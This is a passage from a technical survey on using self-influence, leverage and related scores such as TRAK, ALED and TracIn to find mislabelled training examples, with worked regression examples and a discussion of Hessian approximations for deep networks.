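| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.38 | −1.61 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 | −1.39 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 0.22 | −1.28 | 0.03 |
| **4** | **9 (wrong)** | 4 | **3.20** | 5.00 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 10 | −1 | 0.92 | **−12.50** | **10.78** |

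Self-influence ranks the mislabelled point first, well ahead of the correctly labelled point at 10. The leave-one-out residual and Cook's distance both rank the point at 10 first.

The input 4 is the mean of the inputs, so the wrong label lifts the whole line by 1 without tilting it. Every correct point is then 1 below the line, and the wrong one is 4 above it. Its squared residual of 16 easily makes up for its low leverage. Without the point at 10, however, the wrong label is at the end of the remaining inputs and tilts the line to a slope of 2.5. At 10, that line predicts 22.5, which is 12.5 above the correct recorded label. A large leave-one-out residual at a remote input can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the other points are a poor guide to that input, and we can't tell which from the residual alone.

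In Case B, the label at *x* = 4 is correct and the label at *x* = 10 is 15. The fitted line is *y* = 1.6*x* − 1.4.

| Input | Label | Residual | Self-influence | Leave-one-out residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | **0.243** | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.4 | 0.035 | −0.51 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4 | −1.0 | 0.200 | −1.25 | 0.23 |
| **10** | **15 (wrong)** | 0.4 | 0.147 | **5.00** | **17.25** |

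Now self-influence ranks the wrong label third, behind the correct points at 1 and 4, and the other two scores rank it first.

The wrong label has pulled the line to within 0.4 of the mislabelled point at *x* = 10. The squared residual is therefore only 0.16, and multiplying it by even a very high leverage cannot make it large. The points at 1 and 4 have larger residuals only because the wrong label has tilted the line away from them. Without the mislabelled point, the fitted line is *y* = *x*, which passes through the other four points and predicts 10 at *x* = 10, so the leave-one-out residual is the full error of 5.

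If a model would fit a dataset perfectly but for an error of δ in one label, that example has a residual of (1 − h)δ and a self-influence of δ²h(1 − h)², where h is its leverage. For a given δ, self-influence is zero at a leverage of 0, highest at 1/3, and zero again at 1. It is therefore low for mislabelled examples with very little leverage, because their labels hardly affect the fit, and for those with leverage near 1, because the model nearly reproduces the error.

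### A better estimate of removal can be a worse detector

The two scores disagree because self-influence is the rate of change at full weight, and the rate does not stay constant as the weight falls. If example *i* has weight *w* instead of 1, its residual becomes eᵢ/(1 − (1 − *w*)hᵢ). For the point at 10 in Case A, the size of the residual grows as follows:

| Weight of the example | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
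|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of its residual | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 12.5 |

Most of the growth comes when the example has almost no weight left. Removing the example raises its loss (half the squared residual) by 77.6, while self-influence predicts a rise of 0.92. The prediction is much better for the wrong label at 4, where self-influence predicts a rise of 3.2 and the actual rise is 4.5.

Yet in Case A the poor estimate gives the right ranking, whereas a perfect estimate of the deletion effect would have put the correctly labelled point at 10 first. A score that predicts the deletion effect more accurately is therefore not necessarily better at finding wrong labels.

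A third score gets both cases right. If correct labels vary around the true line with standard deviation σ, the ordinary residual has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − h), as *Linear Model and Extensions* shows, and the leave-one-out residual has one of σ/√(1 − h). At a leverage of 0.92, these are 0.28σ and 3.5σ. Ordinary residuals at remote inputs are therefore small even when the labels are wrong, and leave-one-out residuals there are large even when the labels are right. Dividing either residual by its own standard deviation gives the same result. With *s* as the estimate of σ, this is the standardised residual:

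eᵢ/(*s*√(1 − hᵢ))

In both cases it is 1.73 for the wrong label, and the next largest magnitude is 1.37. The quantity eᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ) equals the drop in the sum of squared residuals when the model is refitted without example *i*. If the data are perfect except for one wrong label, removing that example brings the sum to zero, so no other example can produce a larger drop. This is not guaranteed with several wrong labels, because removing any one of them leaves the others in the fit.

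Self-influence is usually a close estimate of the deletion effect when a model has few parameters and the dataset is large. With 10 parameters and 50,000 examples, for instance, the average leverage is only 0.0002. The error matters more for classifiers built on feature vectors from neural networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on five datasets, one of which had 9,600 pictures of cars and trucks with 2,048 features each. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, refitted the models and found that influence functions typically underestimated the changes. Multiplying each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), where h is its logistic leverage, brought the predictions close to the actual changes in nearly every test.

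They also added a picture of a car labelled "truck" to the training data and estimated how much removing it would change the model's prediction for that picture. The ordinary influence function again underestimated the change, and the rescaled one was much closer. The underestimate matters for detection if an analyst uses the size of an effect to decide which examples to investigate. If the analyst only needs a ranking, it matters when leverage varies widely, because when most examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies their scores by about the same amount and leaves the order nearly unchanged. In the experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, however, influence functions also ranked the removals in the wrong order.

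### The last layer of a classifier

In a neural network with many classes, a common approximation for the last layer makes the self-influence score a simple product of two factors, but the exact score does not have this form.

The last layer takes a feature vector a and multiplies it by a table of parameters with one row per class. This gives each class *c* a number *f*ᶜ. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Let q be the list of probabilities, and let y be a list with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to *f*ᶜ is then the entry of q − y for class *c*, and the gradient for the whole table of parameters is

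(q − y)a′

Each entry is a class's error multiplied by a feature. If the model gives the recorded label a probability near 1, all the errors are near zero. If it gives another class a probability near 1, the error is near −1 for the recorded class and near +1 for that other class.

The second derivatives for one example also have two factors, S ⊗ aa′. The matrix S = diag(q) − qq′ has one row and one column per class, and diag(q) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix and arranges the results in blocks. The exact Hessian is the sum of these products over all the training examples, and the inverse of such a sum does not usually separate into two factors.

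The Kronecker-factored approximation replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages. If A is the table of all the feature vectors and S̄ is the average of S over the training set, then

H ≈ S̄ ⊗ A′A

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the product of the inverses, so self-influence splits into two factors:

g′H⁻¹g ≈ (q − y)′S̄⁺(q − y) × a′(A′A)⁻¹a

The first factor measures disagreement between the prediction and the recorded label. The second is the ordinary leverage of the feature vector. S̄⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S̄, which has no ordinary inverse because adding the same number to every *f*ᶜ leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the analyst adds a small penalty λ to the table of features to keep the calculation stable, ridge leverage replaces ordinary leverage.

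With two classes, the approximation amounts to using the average weight *q*(1 − *q*) for every example in place of its own. The disagreement factor is then (1 − π)², apart from a constant. Four invented examples show how the two factors trade off:

| Example | π | (1 − π)² | Feature leverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common input, right label | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.0000025 |
| Common input, wrong label | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
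| Rare input, right label, uncertain prediction | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Rare input, wrong label | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |

The common input's self-influence is 361 times as high with the wrong label as with the right one. But the rare input with the right label scores nearly three times as high as the common input with the wrong label. Ranking by disagreement alone would put the mislabelled common input above the correctly labelled rare one.

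The approximation is exact if every example has the same S, and it works well if S is unrelated to the features. It is less accurate if the model is uncertain mainly about one kind of input, because the average S̄ is then a poor estimate of the curvature for those inputs. The derivation also treats the feature vectors as fixed, but if the network's earlier layers were trained on the same labels, the features depend on those labels too.

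### Why a high score should indicate a wrong label

The formulas say what self-influence is. Its use for finding wrong labels rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Other training examples do not support a wrong label.
2. The trained model still shows this lack of support.
3. The computed score measures it.
4. Correctly labelled examples rarely look the same.

The claim that other examples do not support a wrong label is about the data. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) explains that a model cannot infer a wrong label from similar examples and so has to memorise it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced the widely used TracIn method, likewise expects training on a mislabelled example to greatly reduce the loss on that example. By contrast, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that many similar examples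 already reduce the loss on an ordinary example, so including it makes little difference. George and colleagues accordingly treat an example's low score as a hint that other examples share its features and label.

The reasoning is convincing for a single "dog" label among a thousand similar photographs of cats, but much less so for systematic label noise. If annotators gave most photographs of one breed the same wrong label, each mislabelled photograph has support from many similar ones with the same label, and the few correctly labelled photographs lack that support.

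Even if a wrong label has no support, the trained model may fit it so closely that self-influence no longer reveals it. Li and colleagues prove that for a softmax classifier the gradient is 1 − π times a direction that depends on the input, the label and how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Self-influence therefore contains the factor (1 − π)². If further training raises the probability π of a wrong label from 0.05 to 0.999, that factor falls from 0.9 to 0.000001, although the data and the label are unchanged. Case B shows the same effect on a small scale, since a line that passes close to the wrong label leaves only a small residual. Fitting also shrinks the scores of correctly labelled examples, so wrong labels still rank highest only if their scores remain larger. Self-influence depends on the size of the gradients, and *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*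 (2024) warns that mislabelled examples can have smaller gradients than clean ones, even when the two point in opposite directions.

The score computed in practice may also differ from the one in the derivation. H is too large to invert for most networks, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Leaving it out gives the squared length of the gradient, which TracIn adds up over several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested one approximation, a Kronecker-factored Hessian, by using it to estimate how removing an example would change the prediction for that example, in neural networks trained on three datasets. The estimates roughly preserved the true ranking, which came from retraining the networks without the examples.

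In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on pictures of clothing and ranked training examples by their effect on the loss for a chosen picture. The model was simple enough to compute the different kinds of influence accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, even with exact calculations. The ranking from a single gradient step, which does not use H, was almost unrelated to the one that uses H⁻¹. This test concerned influence on other pictures, but it suggests that success with one version of self-influence is weak evidence for another.

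Correctly labelled examples usually far outnumber mislabelled ones, so they can fill much of the top of the ranking even if only a small share of them score high.

*Influence Sketching* (2016), which extended Cook's distance to very large regressions, offers evidence for the score. It collected judgements of how trustworthy each label was in a sample of its training data. Influence separated the distrusted labels from the others more clearly than residuals did, so the leverage factor added useful information there.

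Other sources show that the top of a ranking can contain outliers and ambiguous examples as well as mislabelled ones. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes strong self-influence as typical of both outliers and mislabelled examples. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* examined ImageNet photographs from the top tenth by self-influence and found some that were mislabelled and others that were ambiguous, with cluttered backgrounds and several objects besides the labelled one. Nickl and colleagues describe their most sensitive examples as "possibly mislabeled or just ambiguous".

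An example can have high influence even when its label is correct and unambiguous. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, studied how far a classifier's parameters move when one example is removed, using simulated data in which every label followed a fixed rule and none was wrong. A small minority of examples still had much more influence than the rest. On average, influence was greatest near the boundary between the two classes, where a correct label provides the most information about the boundary's position.

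## Leverage computed on a network's gradients

Leverage can cover all of a neural network's parameters, not only its last layer, if each example's gradient is used as its feature vector. Whether the score can find wrong labels depends on which gradient is used, because only some gradients depend on the label.

### TRAK: a network treated as a logistic regression

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for estimating how much each training example contributes to a network's prediction for another example, without retraining the network thousands of times. The method approximates the network by a logistic regression, because a good formula for estimating these contributions already existed for logistic regression.

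TRAK takes the model's output for an example to be the log-odds of its recorded label, *f* = log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the probability that the model gives to that label. It then replaces *f* with a linear approximation around the trained parameters θ̂:

*f*(θ) ≈ *f*(θ̂) + ∇*f*(θ̂)′(θ − θ̂)

The cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + e^(−*f*)), the loss of a two-class logistic regression, however many classes the network has. When *f* is linear in θ, training the network is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression with the gradient ∇*f* as the feature vector.

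That vector has one entry per parameter, which can mean billions. TRAK multiplies it by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter vector, φ, and this roughly preserves the dot products between examples. Let Φ be the table with one φ per row. The effect of training example *i* on the log-odds of example *z* is then approximately

φ(*z*)′(Φ′Φ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − πᵢ)

The formula for logistic regression also includes the weights π(1 − π) and divides by one minus the leverage. Park and colleagues dropped both because neither made much difference in tests. The full method averages the result over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

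When *z* is the training example itself, the expression for the effect on the log-odds becomes *h*ᵢ(1 − πᵢ), where *h*ᵢ is the example's leverage among the gradients. The effect on the loss has another factor of 1 − πᵢ, so it is (1 − πᵢ)²*h*ᵢ, the same form as self-influence in the last layer.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that, for models with fewer parameters than training examples, the error from the linear approximation can be as large as the influence being estimated, including an example's influence on its own prediction. The random projection also distorts the estimates. Shortening the gradient from *d* entries to *k* shrinks an example's influence on itself to about *k*/*d* of its original size, but its influence on an unrelated example only to about √(*k*/*d*), so the two become harder to tell apart.

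In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, the 5th percentile of true self-influence was 1.66 times the 95th percentile of true influence on unrelated examples. This ratio fell to 1.49 after the linear approximation and to 0.42 after projection to 20 dimensions. TRAK can therefore separate training examples that matter to a prediction from unrelated ones if the projection keeps enough dimensions, but it does not preserve their exact order. Finding wrong labels requires comparing the self-influence of different examples, and the proofs do not guarantee that TRAK preserves the order of these values.

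### A bound on how far attributions can move

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* starts from TRAK but leaves out the factor 1 − πᵢ. Its score for an example is

φ′Q⁻¹φ, with Q = (1/*n*)Σφⱼφⱼ′ + λI

The paper calls this score self-influence and equates it with leverage. The score is exactly *n* times the ridge leverage of φ with a penalty of *n*λ. The paper uses λ = 0.0001, so with 50,000 examples the penalty is 5. The score measures an example's effect on its own loss, another sense of self-influence, only if φ includes the model's error.

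The paper's theorem concerns the TRAK score between a test example and a training example, φₜ′Q⁻¹φᵢ, and limits how much the score can change if the training data shift slightly. The proof has four steps:

1. **Reweighting.** Give a little extra weight to an example with gradient φ. This changes Q, and the TRAK score changes at a rate that depends on φ only through the product S = (φₜ′Q⁻¹φ)(φᵢ′Q⁻¹φ).
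2. **Whitening.** Replace every φ with ψ = Q^(−½)φ. This rescales the gradients so that they vary about equally in all directions. The score φ′Q⁻¹φ is now simply the squared length of ψ, and S is (ψₜ′ψ)(ψᵢ′ψ).
3. **Cauchy–Schwarz.** The derivative of S with respect to ψ is ψₜ(ψᵢ′ψ) + ψᵢ(ψₜ′ψ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the derivative has a length of at most 2|ψₜ||ψᵢ||ψ|.
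4. **The largest example.** Replace |ψ| with R, the greatest length in the training set. This gives a bound of L = 2|ψₜ||ψᵢ|R.

If turning the old training data into the new requires moving them an average distance of ε in the whitened space, the TRAK score changes by at most about εL. This bound assumes that the network stays fixed and only Q changes with the data, so it does not cover retraining the network.

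The paper describes the score as "precisely the Lipschitz constant", meaning the greatest rate at which the attribution can change. The theorem proves only an upper bound, but a fairly tight one. If the data can move in any direction within the radius R, the exact constant is R(|ψₜ||ψᵢ| + |ψₜ′ψᵢ|), which lies between half of L and L. Real data may never move in the worst direction, so actual changes can be much smaller.

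The bound is also on the absolute change in the TRAK score. If φᵢ doubles in length while Q stays the same, both the score and its greatest possible change double. An example with a long ψ is therefore "unstable" partly because all its attributions are large.

The paper uses the theorem mainly to certify rankings. The bounds guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs of attributions with whitened distances between gradients, but were too loose to guarantee the order of any pair with ordinary distances. The two results are not directly comparable, because a shift of size ε is a different change to the data under each distance.

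### From unstable to mislabelled

The paper then argues that unstable examples are likely to be mislabelled because wrong labels violate the process that generated the data, so mislabelled examples must lie in sparse regions of the feature space.

The evidence for a link between instability and wrong labels is a single experiment. The link does not follow from the theorem, which holds for any φ, including one that ignores the labels and so cannot detect random flips.

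The experiment used ResNet-18, an image classifier that had already been trained on ImageNet. The researchers kept all its layers fixed except the last, which they trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 after corrupting 10% of the labels. The last layer has 512 features and a constant for each of ten classes, or 5,130 parameters. They then ranked the photographs by φ′Q⁻¹φ:

| Measure | Result | For comparison |
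|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.970 | 0.5 for a random ranking |
| Average precision | 0.796 | About 0.10 for a random ranking |
| Mean score of mislabelled examples, relative to the rest | 5.12 times | 1 if the score ignored labels |
| Wrong labels found in the top 20% | 94.1% | 20% for a random ranking |

An inspector who checked the top 10,000 photographs would find 4,705 of the 5,000 wrong labels, so 47% of the photographs checked would be mislabelled, which matches the precision calculated earlier. The other 40,000 photographs would contain 295 wrong labels, an error rate of 0.7%, compared with 10% in the full set.

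These are strong results, and they show that the label must have entered the score somewhere.

### Three choices of gradient

Let a be the feature vector that enters the last layer. There are three natural choices for φ.

If φ = a, the input features alone, the score is ordinary leverage, which cannot detect random label flips unless the network learned its features from the wrong labels. The ResNet's earlier layers were not trained on the CIFAR-10 labels, so this choice would have given an expected AUROC of 0.5. The actual result was 0.970, which rules it out.

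Leverage can be computed on the gradient of the recorded class's logit, which is the last layer's output for that class before the softmax. This gradient has the feature vector a in that class's row and zeros in every other row. The gradients of two examples with different labels therefore have a dot product of zero, and Q splits into ten blocks, one per class. The score measures how far an example lies from others with the same recorded label. A cat labelled "dog" scores high because its features are unlike those of most dogs, whatever the model predicts for it.

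This version penalises small classes. Leverages within a class add up to at most the number of features, however few examples the class has. With a negligible λ, the average score in a class with 500 examples is therefore ten times that in a class with 5,000. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so the experiment could not reveal this problem.

**The gradient of the loss** is, for the last layer, the (q − y)a′ derived earlier. It includes the residual, so the score is high only if the model's prediction also differs from the label. Q is then λI plus the average outer product of each loss gradient with itself. This average is the empirical Fisher matrix, a common stand-in for the Hessian. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) rewrites TRAK in this form.

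A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose cats and dogs differ in one feature, which follows a bell curve around 0 for cats and around 4 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The classes are equally large, 10% of the labels in each are flipped, and the model is a logistic regression fitted to the recorded labels. With a large dataset and a negligible λ, φ′Q⁻¹φ takes these values:

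| Photograph | Input features | Labelled class's logit | Loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat (at 0), labelled "cat" | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary cat (at 0), labelled "dog" | 1.8 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| Unusual cat (at −4), labelled "cat" | 8.2 | 17.9 | 0.0006 |

With input features, the ordinary cat gets the same score under either label. The gradient of the labelled class's logit separates the two labels, but it ranks the correctly labelled unusual cat above the mislabelled ordinary cat. The loss gradient ranks all three correctly, because the model gives the animal at −4 a probability of almost 1 of being a cat. No choice of φ would help with a cat at 4, because a cat there labelled "cat" has the same input and label as a mislabelled dog.

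TRAK uses the gradient of the log-odds, which equals the loss gradient divided by −(1 − π). This division removes the size of the model's error. With two classes, changing the label only reverses the sign of φ, so φ′Q⁻¹φ stays the same and the table's first column applies. With more classes, the direction of φ still carries some information about the label. TRAK's separate factor of 1 − π restores the error, and a score that drops this factor needs to include the error some other way. Even with the factor, TRAK may not be the best choice for finding wrong labels. In a test on handwritten digits in *f-INE* (2025), it found fewer of them than TracIn or ordinary influence functions.

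### Which gradient produced the 0.970

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* defines φ in two ways. The main text uses the gradient of the network's output, without specifying which of the ten outputs, and the implementation appendix uses the gradient of the loss. The description of the detection experiment does not specify which definition the researchers used, and the paper links to no code. The appendix is more likely to match what they ran, so the score probably included the residual.

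If so, much of the success may have come from the residual and little from leverage. The paper does not compare its score with any other detector, not even the plain loss, which does not require Q. The plain loss would probably have done well here. A last layer with 5,130 parameters and fixed features cannot easily fit 5,000 wrong labels scattered at random among 50,000 photographs, so the loss on most of them should stay high. The experiment shows that the combined score works in favourable conditions, but not that dividing by Q improves it.

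The ranking depends on λ, but the paper reports only one value, so testing several would also have been useful. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, a large empirical comparison, found that most attribution methods are sensitive to some of their settings.

### Comparing the recorded class with the alternative

The gradient of the labelled class's logit compares an example only with its recorded class. Wrong labels distort that class, and an unusual example looks the same as a mislabelled one. In the cats and dogs example, the flipped labels raise the variance of each recorded class from 1 to 2.44, and the squared distance of the mislabelled cat from the "dog" class falls from 16 to 5.3.

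*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for tasks with two classes. Its method, ALED, reduces the features just before the last layer to a few dimensions, which are the line between the two class means and some random directions. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class with the minimum covariance determinant, the robust method that relies on the most compact subset of the data. For each example, ALED computes the likelihood of the features under each class, averaged over ten sets of random directions, and divides the average for the other class by the average for the recorded class. By default it flags the label if this ratio is above 2.

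The ratio can distinguish examples that are equally far from the centre of their recorded class. Suppose the robust fits recover the true distributions of cats and dogs. The ordinary cat labelled "dog" and the unusual cat labelled "cat" both lie four standard deviations from the centre of their recorded class. The mislabelled cat fits the other class about 3,000 times better than its recorded one, while the unusual cat fits the other class far worse than its own, so ALED would flag only the mislabelled cat.

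Chaudhry and colleagues tested ALED on four sets of medical images with 5% of the labels flipped at random. They compared it with Cleanlab, a popular tool that looks for wrong labels using the model's predicted probabilities. With a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the noisy labels, the averages over three runs were:

| Images | Wrong labels flagged by ALED | Precision of ALED | Wrong labels flagged by Cleanlab | Precision of Cleanlab |
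|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 85% | 84% | 42% | 94% |
| Blood cells | 91% | 96% | 29% | 100% |
| Retinas | 47% | 32% | 14% | 26% |
| Breast scans | 7% | 29% | 0% | None flagged |

ALED found far more of the wrong labels than the other method in three of the four datasets. Neither method worked on the fourth, a set of breast scans with only 546 training images.

However, most of the advantage came from the cut-off. Chaudhry and colleagues note that the two methods often had a similar area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the examples are ranked. Someone checking examples in ranked order would therefore often do about as well with the model's predicted probabilities as with a model of each class's features.

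ALED also depends on features that roughly follow a bell curve within each class, which is more plausible for pretrained networks. With the same type of network trained from scratch on the chest X-rays, ALED still flagged 90% of the wrong labels, but its precision fell to 57%, compared with 96% for Cleanlab. ALED also has to split tasks with more than two classes into several two-class problems, which adds computation.

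## Estimating self-influence in deep networks

The formula for self-influence, g′H⁻¹g, requires inverting the Hessian H, which is practical for a regression with a few thousand parameters. For a large network, researchers replace H⁻¹ with something easier to compute, and their choice affects what the score measures and how it ranks the examples.

From here on, H is the Hessian of the average loss instead of the total, because most of these methods use the average. The exact ranking is the same either way.

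### Why the exact formula is out of reach

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 625 trillion entries and would fill about 2,500 terabytes. According to Koh and Liang, building and inverting the Hessian takes about *np*² + *p*³ operations, where *n* is the number of training examples and *p* is the number of parameters.

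Even with unlimited computing power, H may have no inverse. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along each one. The formula divides by these curvatures, so it fails if any direction is flat. Kim, Kim and Yang (2023) prove in *GEX* that a network with *p* parameters and *K* outputs that fits *n* examples perfectly under squared error has at least *p* − *nK* flat directions. In such a network with 25 million parameters, ten outputs and 50,000 examples, at least 24.5 million directions are flat.

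The loss may curve downwards along other directions. A gradient component of 0.1 along a direction with curvature −0.01 adds 0.1²/(−0.01) = −1 to the score, although self-influence should never be negative. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* encountered this problem with a large image model whose training had ended at a saddle point, and left out the directions with negative curvature.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, to save money or to avoid overfitting. If they then removed an example and resumed training, much of the change in the parameters would come from the extra training, not from the missing example.

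### What damping does

The usual remedy has two parts. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, describe both. The Gauss–Newton matrix G replaces H. It treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, which removes all negative curvature for the usual losses. Damping then adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so that no direction is flat. The score becomes

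g′(G + λI)⁻¹g = Σₖ(g′uₖ)²/(μₖ + λ)

where uₖ is an eigenvector of G and μₖ its curvature.

Damping can reverse the ranking of two examples by self-influence. Suppose example A has a gradient of length 2 along a direction with curvature 1, and example B has a gradient of length 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01.

| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
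| 1 | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

Without damping, B ranks far above A because the other examples add little curvature in the direction of B's gradient. Above λ = 0.32, A ranks first. As λ grows further, A's score approaches 4/λ and B's approaches 1/λ. These are their squared gradient norms divided by λ, so strong damping ranks examples by gradient norm.

For a network's last layer, the squared gradient norm is the squared error in the predicted probabilities times the squared length of the feature vector. This score still depends on the label through the error, but it uses the feature vector's length instead of its leverage. If the errors are equal, a feature vector in a common direction therefore scores as high as an equally long one in a rare direction.

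Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, say that setting λ too low may leave the matrix without an inverse, while setting it too high makes the inverse resemble the identity matrix. They argue for dropping the inverse. In one test, they trained a small network on 200 points from two interlocking crescents, 20 of them with flipped labels, and scored each point by its effect on the loss for a separate set. The score with the inverse Hessian mixed the flipped points with normal ones, while the plain product of gradients separated them. The two scores agreed almost perfectly for a logistic regression on simpler data. The researchers suspect that errors in the approximate inverse explain the failure on the crescents, but this was a toy problem and the test did not measure self-influence.

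### LiSSA

LiSSA, which Koh and Liang brought to influence functions, estimates H⁻¹g without ever building H. It relies on the fact that a computer can multiply H by a given vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. The procedure is:

1. Start with r = g.
2. Draw a small random batch of training examples and multiply their Hessian, H̃, by r.
3. Replace r with g + r − α(H̃r + λr), where α is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.
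4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until r settles. αr is then an estimate of (H + λI)⁻¹g, and its product with g is the score.

With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5, g = 1, α = 1 and no damping, r takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches the correct value of 2. If the curvature is 0.01, the correct value is 100, but r has reached only 64 after 100 rounds and needs about 460 to come within 1%. r therefore converges slowly in flat directions, and stopping early underweights them much as damping does.

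LiSSA is poorly suited to self-influence. To find every training example's influence on one test example, Koh and Liang run it once, on the test example's gradient, and multiply the result by each training gradient. Self-influence uses a different gradient for each training example, so LiSSA has to be run again for each one. In their check on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang used 5,000 rounds and averaged ten repeats. For 50,000 examples, even one 5,000-round repeat per example would take 250 million Hessian multiplications.

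### Arnoldi projection

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* avoids the repetition by doing the expensive work once for the whole dataset. It starts from a random vector v and computes Hv, H²v and so on, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After about 200 multiplications, these vectors capture the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The method keeps the top *R* of them, often between 10 and 100, and scores each example by

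Σₖ(g′uₖ)²/μₖ, for *k* = 1 to *R*

This replaces a table of *p*² entries with *R* directions and *R* curvatures. The initial computation took 15 hours for an image model with 300 million parameters. Scoring is then fast, because the computer can calculate each g′uₖ without storing the full gradient. With ten directions, scoring for a translation model processed 2.2 million sentence pairs an hour. At that rate, 100 million pairs would take about two days.

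Arnoldi projection discards the flattest directions, which should carry the most weight because the formula divides by curvature. Kim and colleagues criticise the method on this ground. The defence in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* is, in effect, that flat directions also carry the most noise. If the estimate of H contains random errors, the variance of the result along a direction with curvature μ is proportional to 1/μ², so a direction with a curvature of 0.01 has 10,000 times the variance of one with a curvature of 1.

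One experiment supports this defence. On a network with about 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute *H* exactly, the truncated score detected mislabelled digits better than the exact score when *R* was large enough. The researchers attribute this to directions with almost no curvature, which distort the exact inverse.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

The Kronecker approximation introduced earlier for the last layer works for other layers too. Let a be the vector that enters a layer and d the derivative of the loss with respect to what comes out, so that the layer's gradient is da′. K-FAC treats the layers as independent of one another, and treats a and d as independent within each layer. Self-influence is then a sum over layers:

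Σ(d′S⁻¹d)(a′A⁻¹a)

where A is the average of aa′ and S the average of dd′. The second factor is *n* times the leverage of the layer's input, so every layer contributes its own product of leverage and error. To compute S, K-FAC draws labels at random from the model's predicted probabilities instead of using the recorded ones, which would give the less accurate empirical Fisher matrix.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, and inverting it would take roughly 10¹⁸ operations. A and S have a million entries each, and inverting both takes roughly two billion operations.

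Grosse and colleagues use EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC that keeps its eigenvectors but re-estimates the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. Damping then only requires adding λ to each curvature. They applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. However, they included only some of the layers and studied influence on a model's answers, not self-influence.

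### DataInf

*DataInf* (2023) introduced a method for models that developers adapt by training a small set of added parameters, a technique known as LoRA. It approximates H, layer by layer, by the average of gⱼgⱼ′ over the training examples. The exact calculation would add λI to this average and invert the result. DataInf inverts gⱼgⱼ′ + λI for each example separately, which has a simple formula, and averages the inverses. A layer's contribution to self-influence becomes

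(1/λ)[|g|² − (1/*n*)Σⱼ(gⱼ′g)²/(λ + |gⱼ|²)]

The average of the inverses can be computed from products of gradients, without forming a large matrix. It is never smaller than the inverse of the average, which it replaces, and can be much larger. For example, with one parameter, squared gradients of 1 and 9, and λ = 1, the average of the inverses is 0.30, while the inverse of the average is 1/6, or about 0.17.

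The formula also shows that DataInf can come close to ignoring curvature. The term it subtracts from |g|² is always smaller than |g|² times the average squared cosine between g and the other gradients. If that average is 0.05, the layer's score is within 5% of |g|²/λ, and ranking by it is almost the same as ranking by gradient norm. A small average is likely when a layer has many parameters, because gradients then tend to be nearly perpendicular. DataInf is more accurate when there are few parameters, which is why it suits LoRA.

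The method quickly computes influence on a fixed set of test examples. But computing self-influence directly requires the product of every pair of training gradients, so the running time grows with *n*².

### TracIn

TracIn starts from the training process instead of the minimum. When training takes a step of size η against an example's gradient, the loss on that example falls by about η|g|². *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* defines an example's self-influence as the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used it. Few developers save every step, so in practice the sum runs over a few checkpoints:

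Σₜηₜ|gₜ|²

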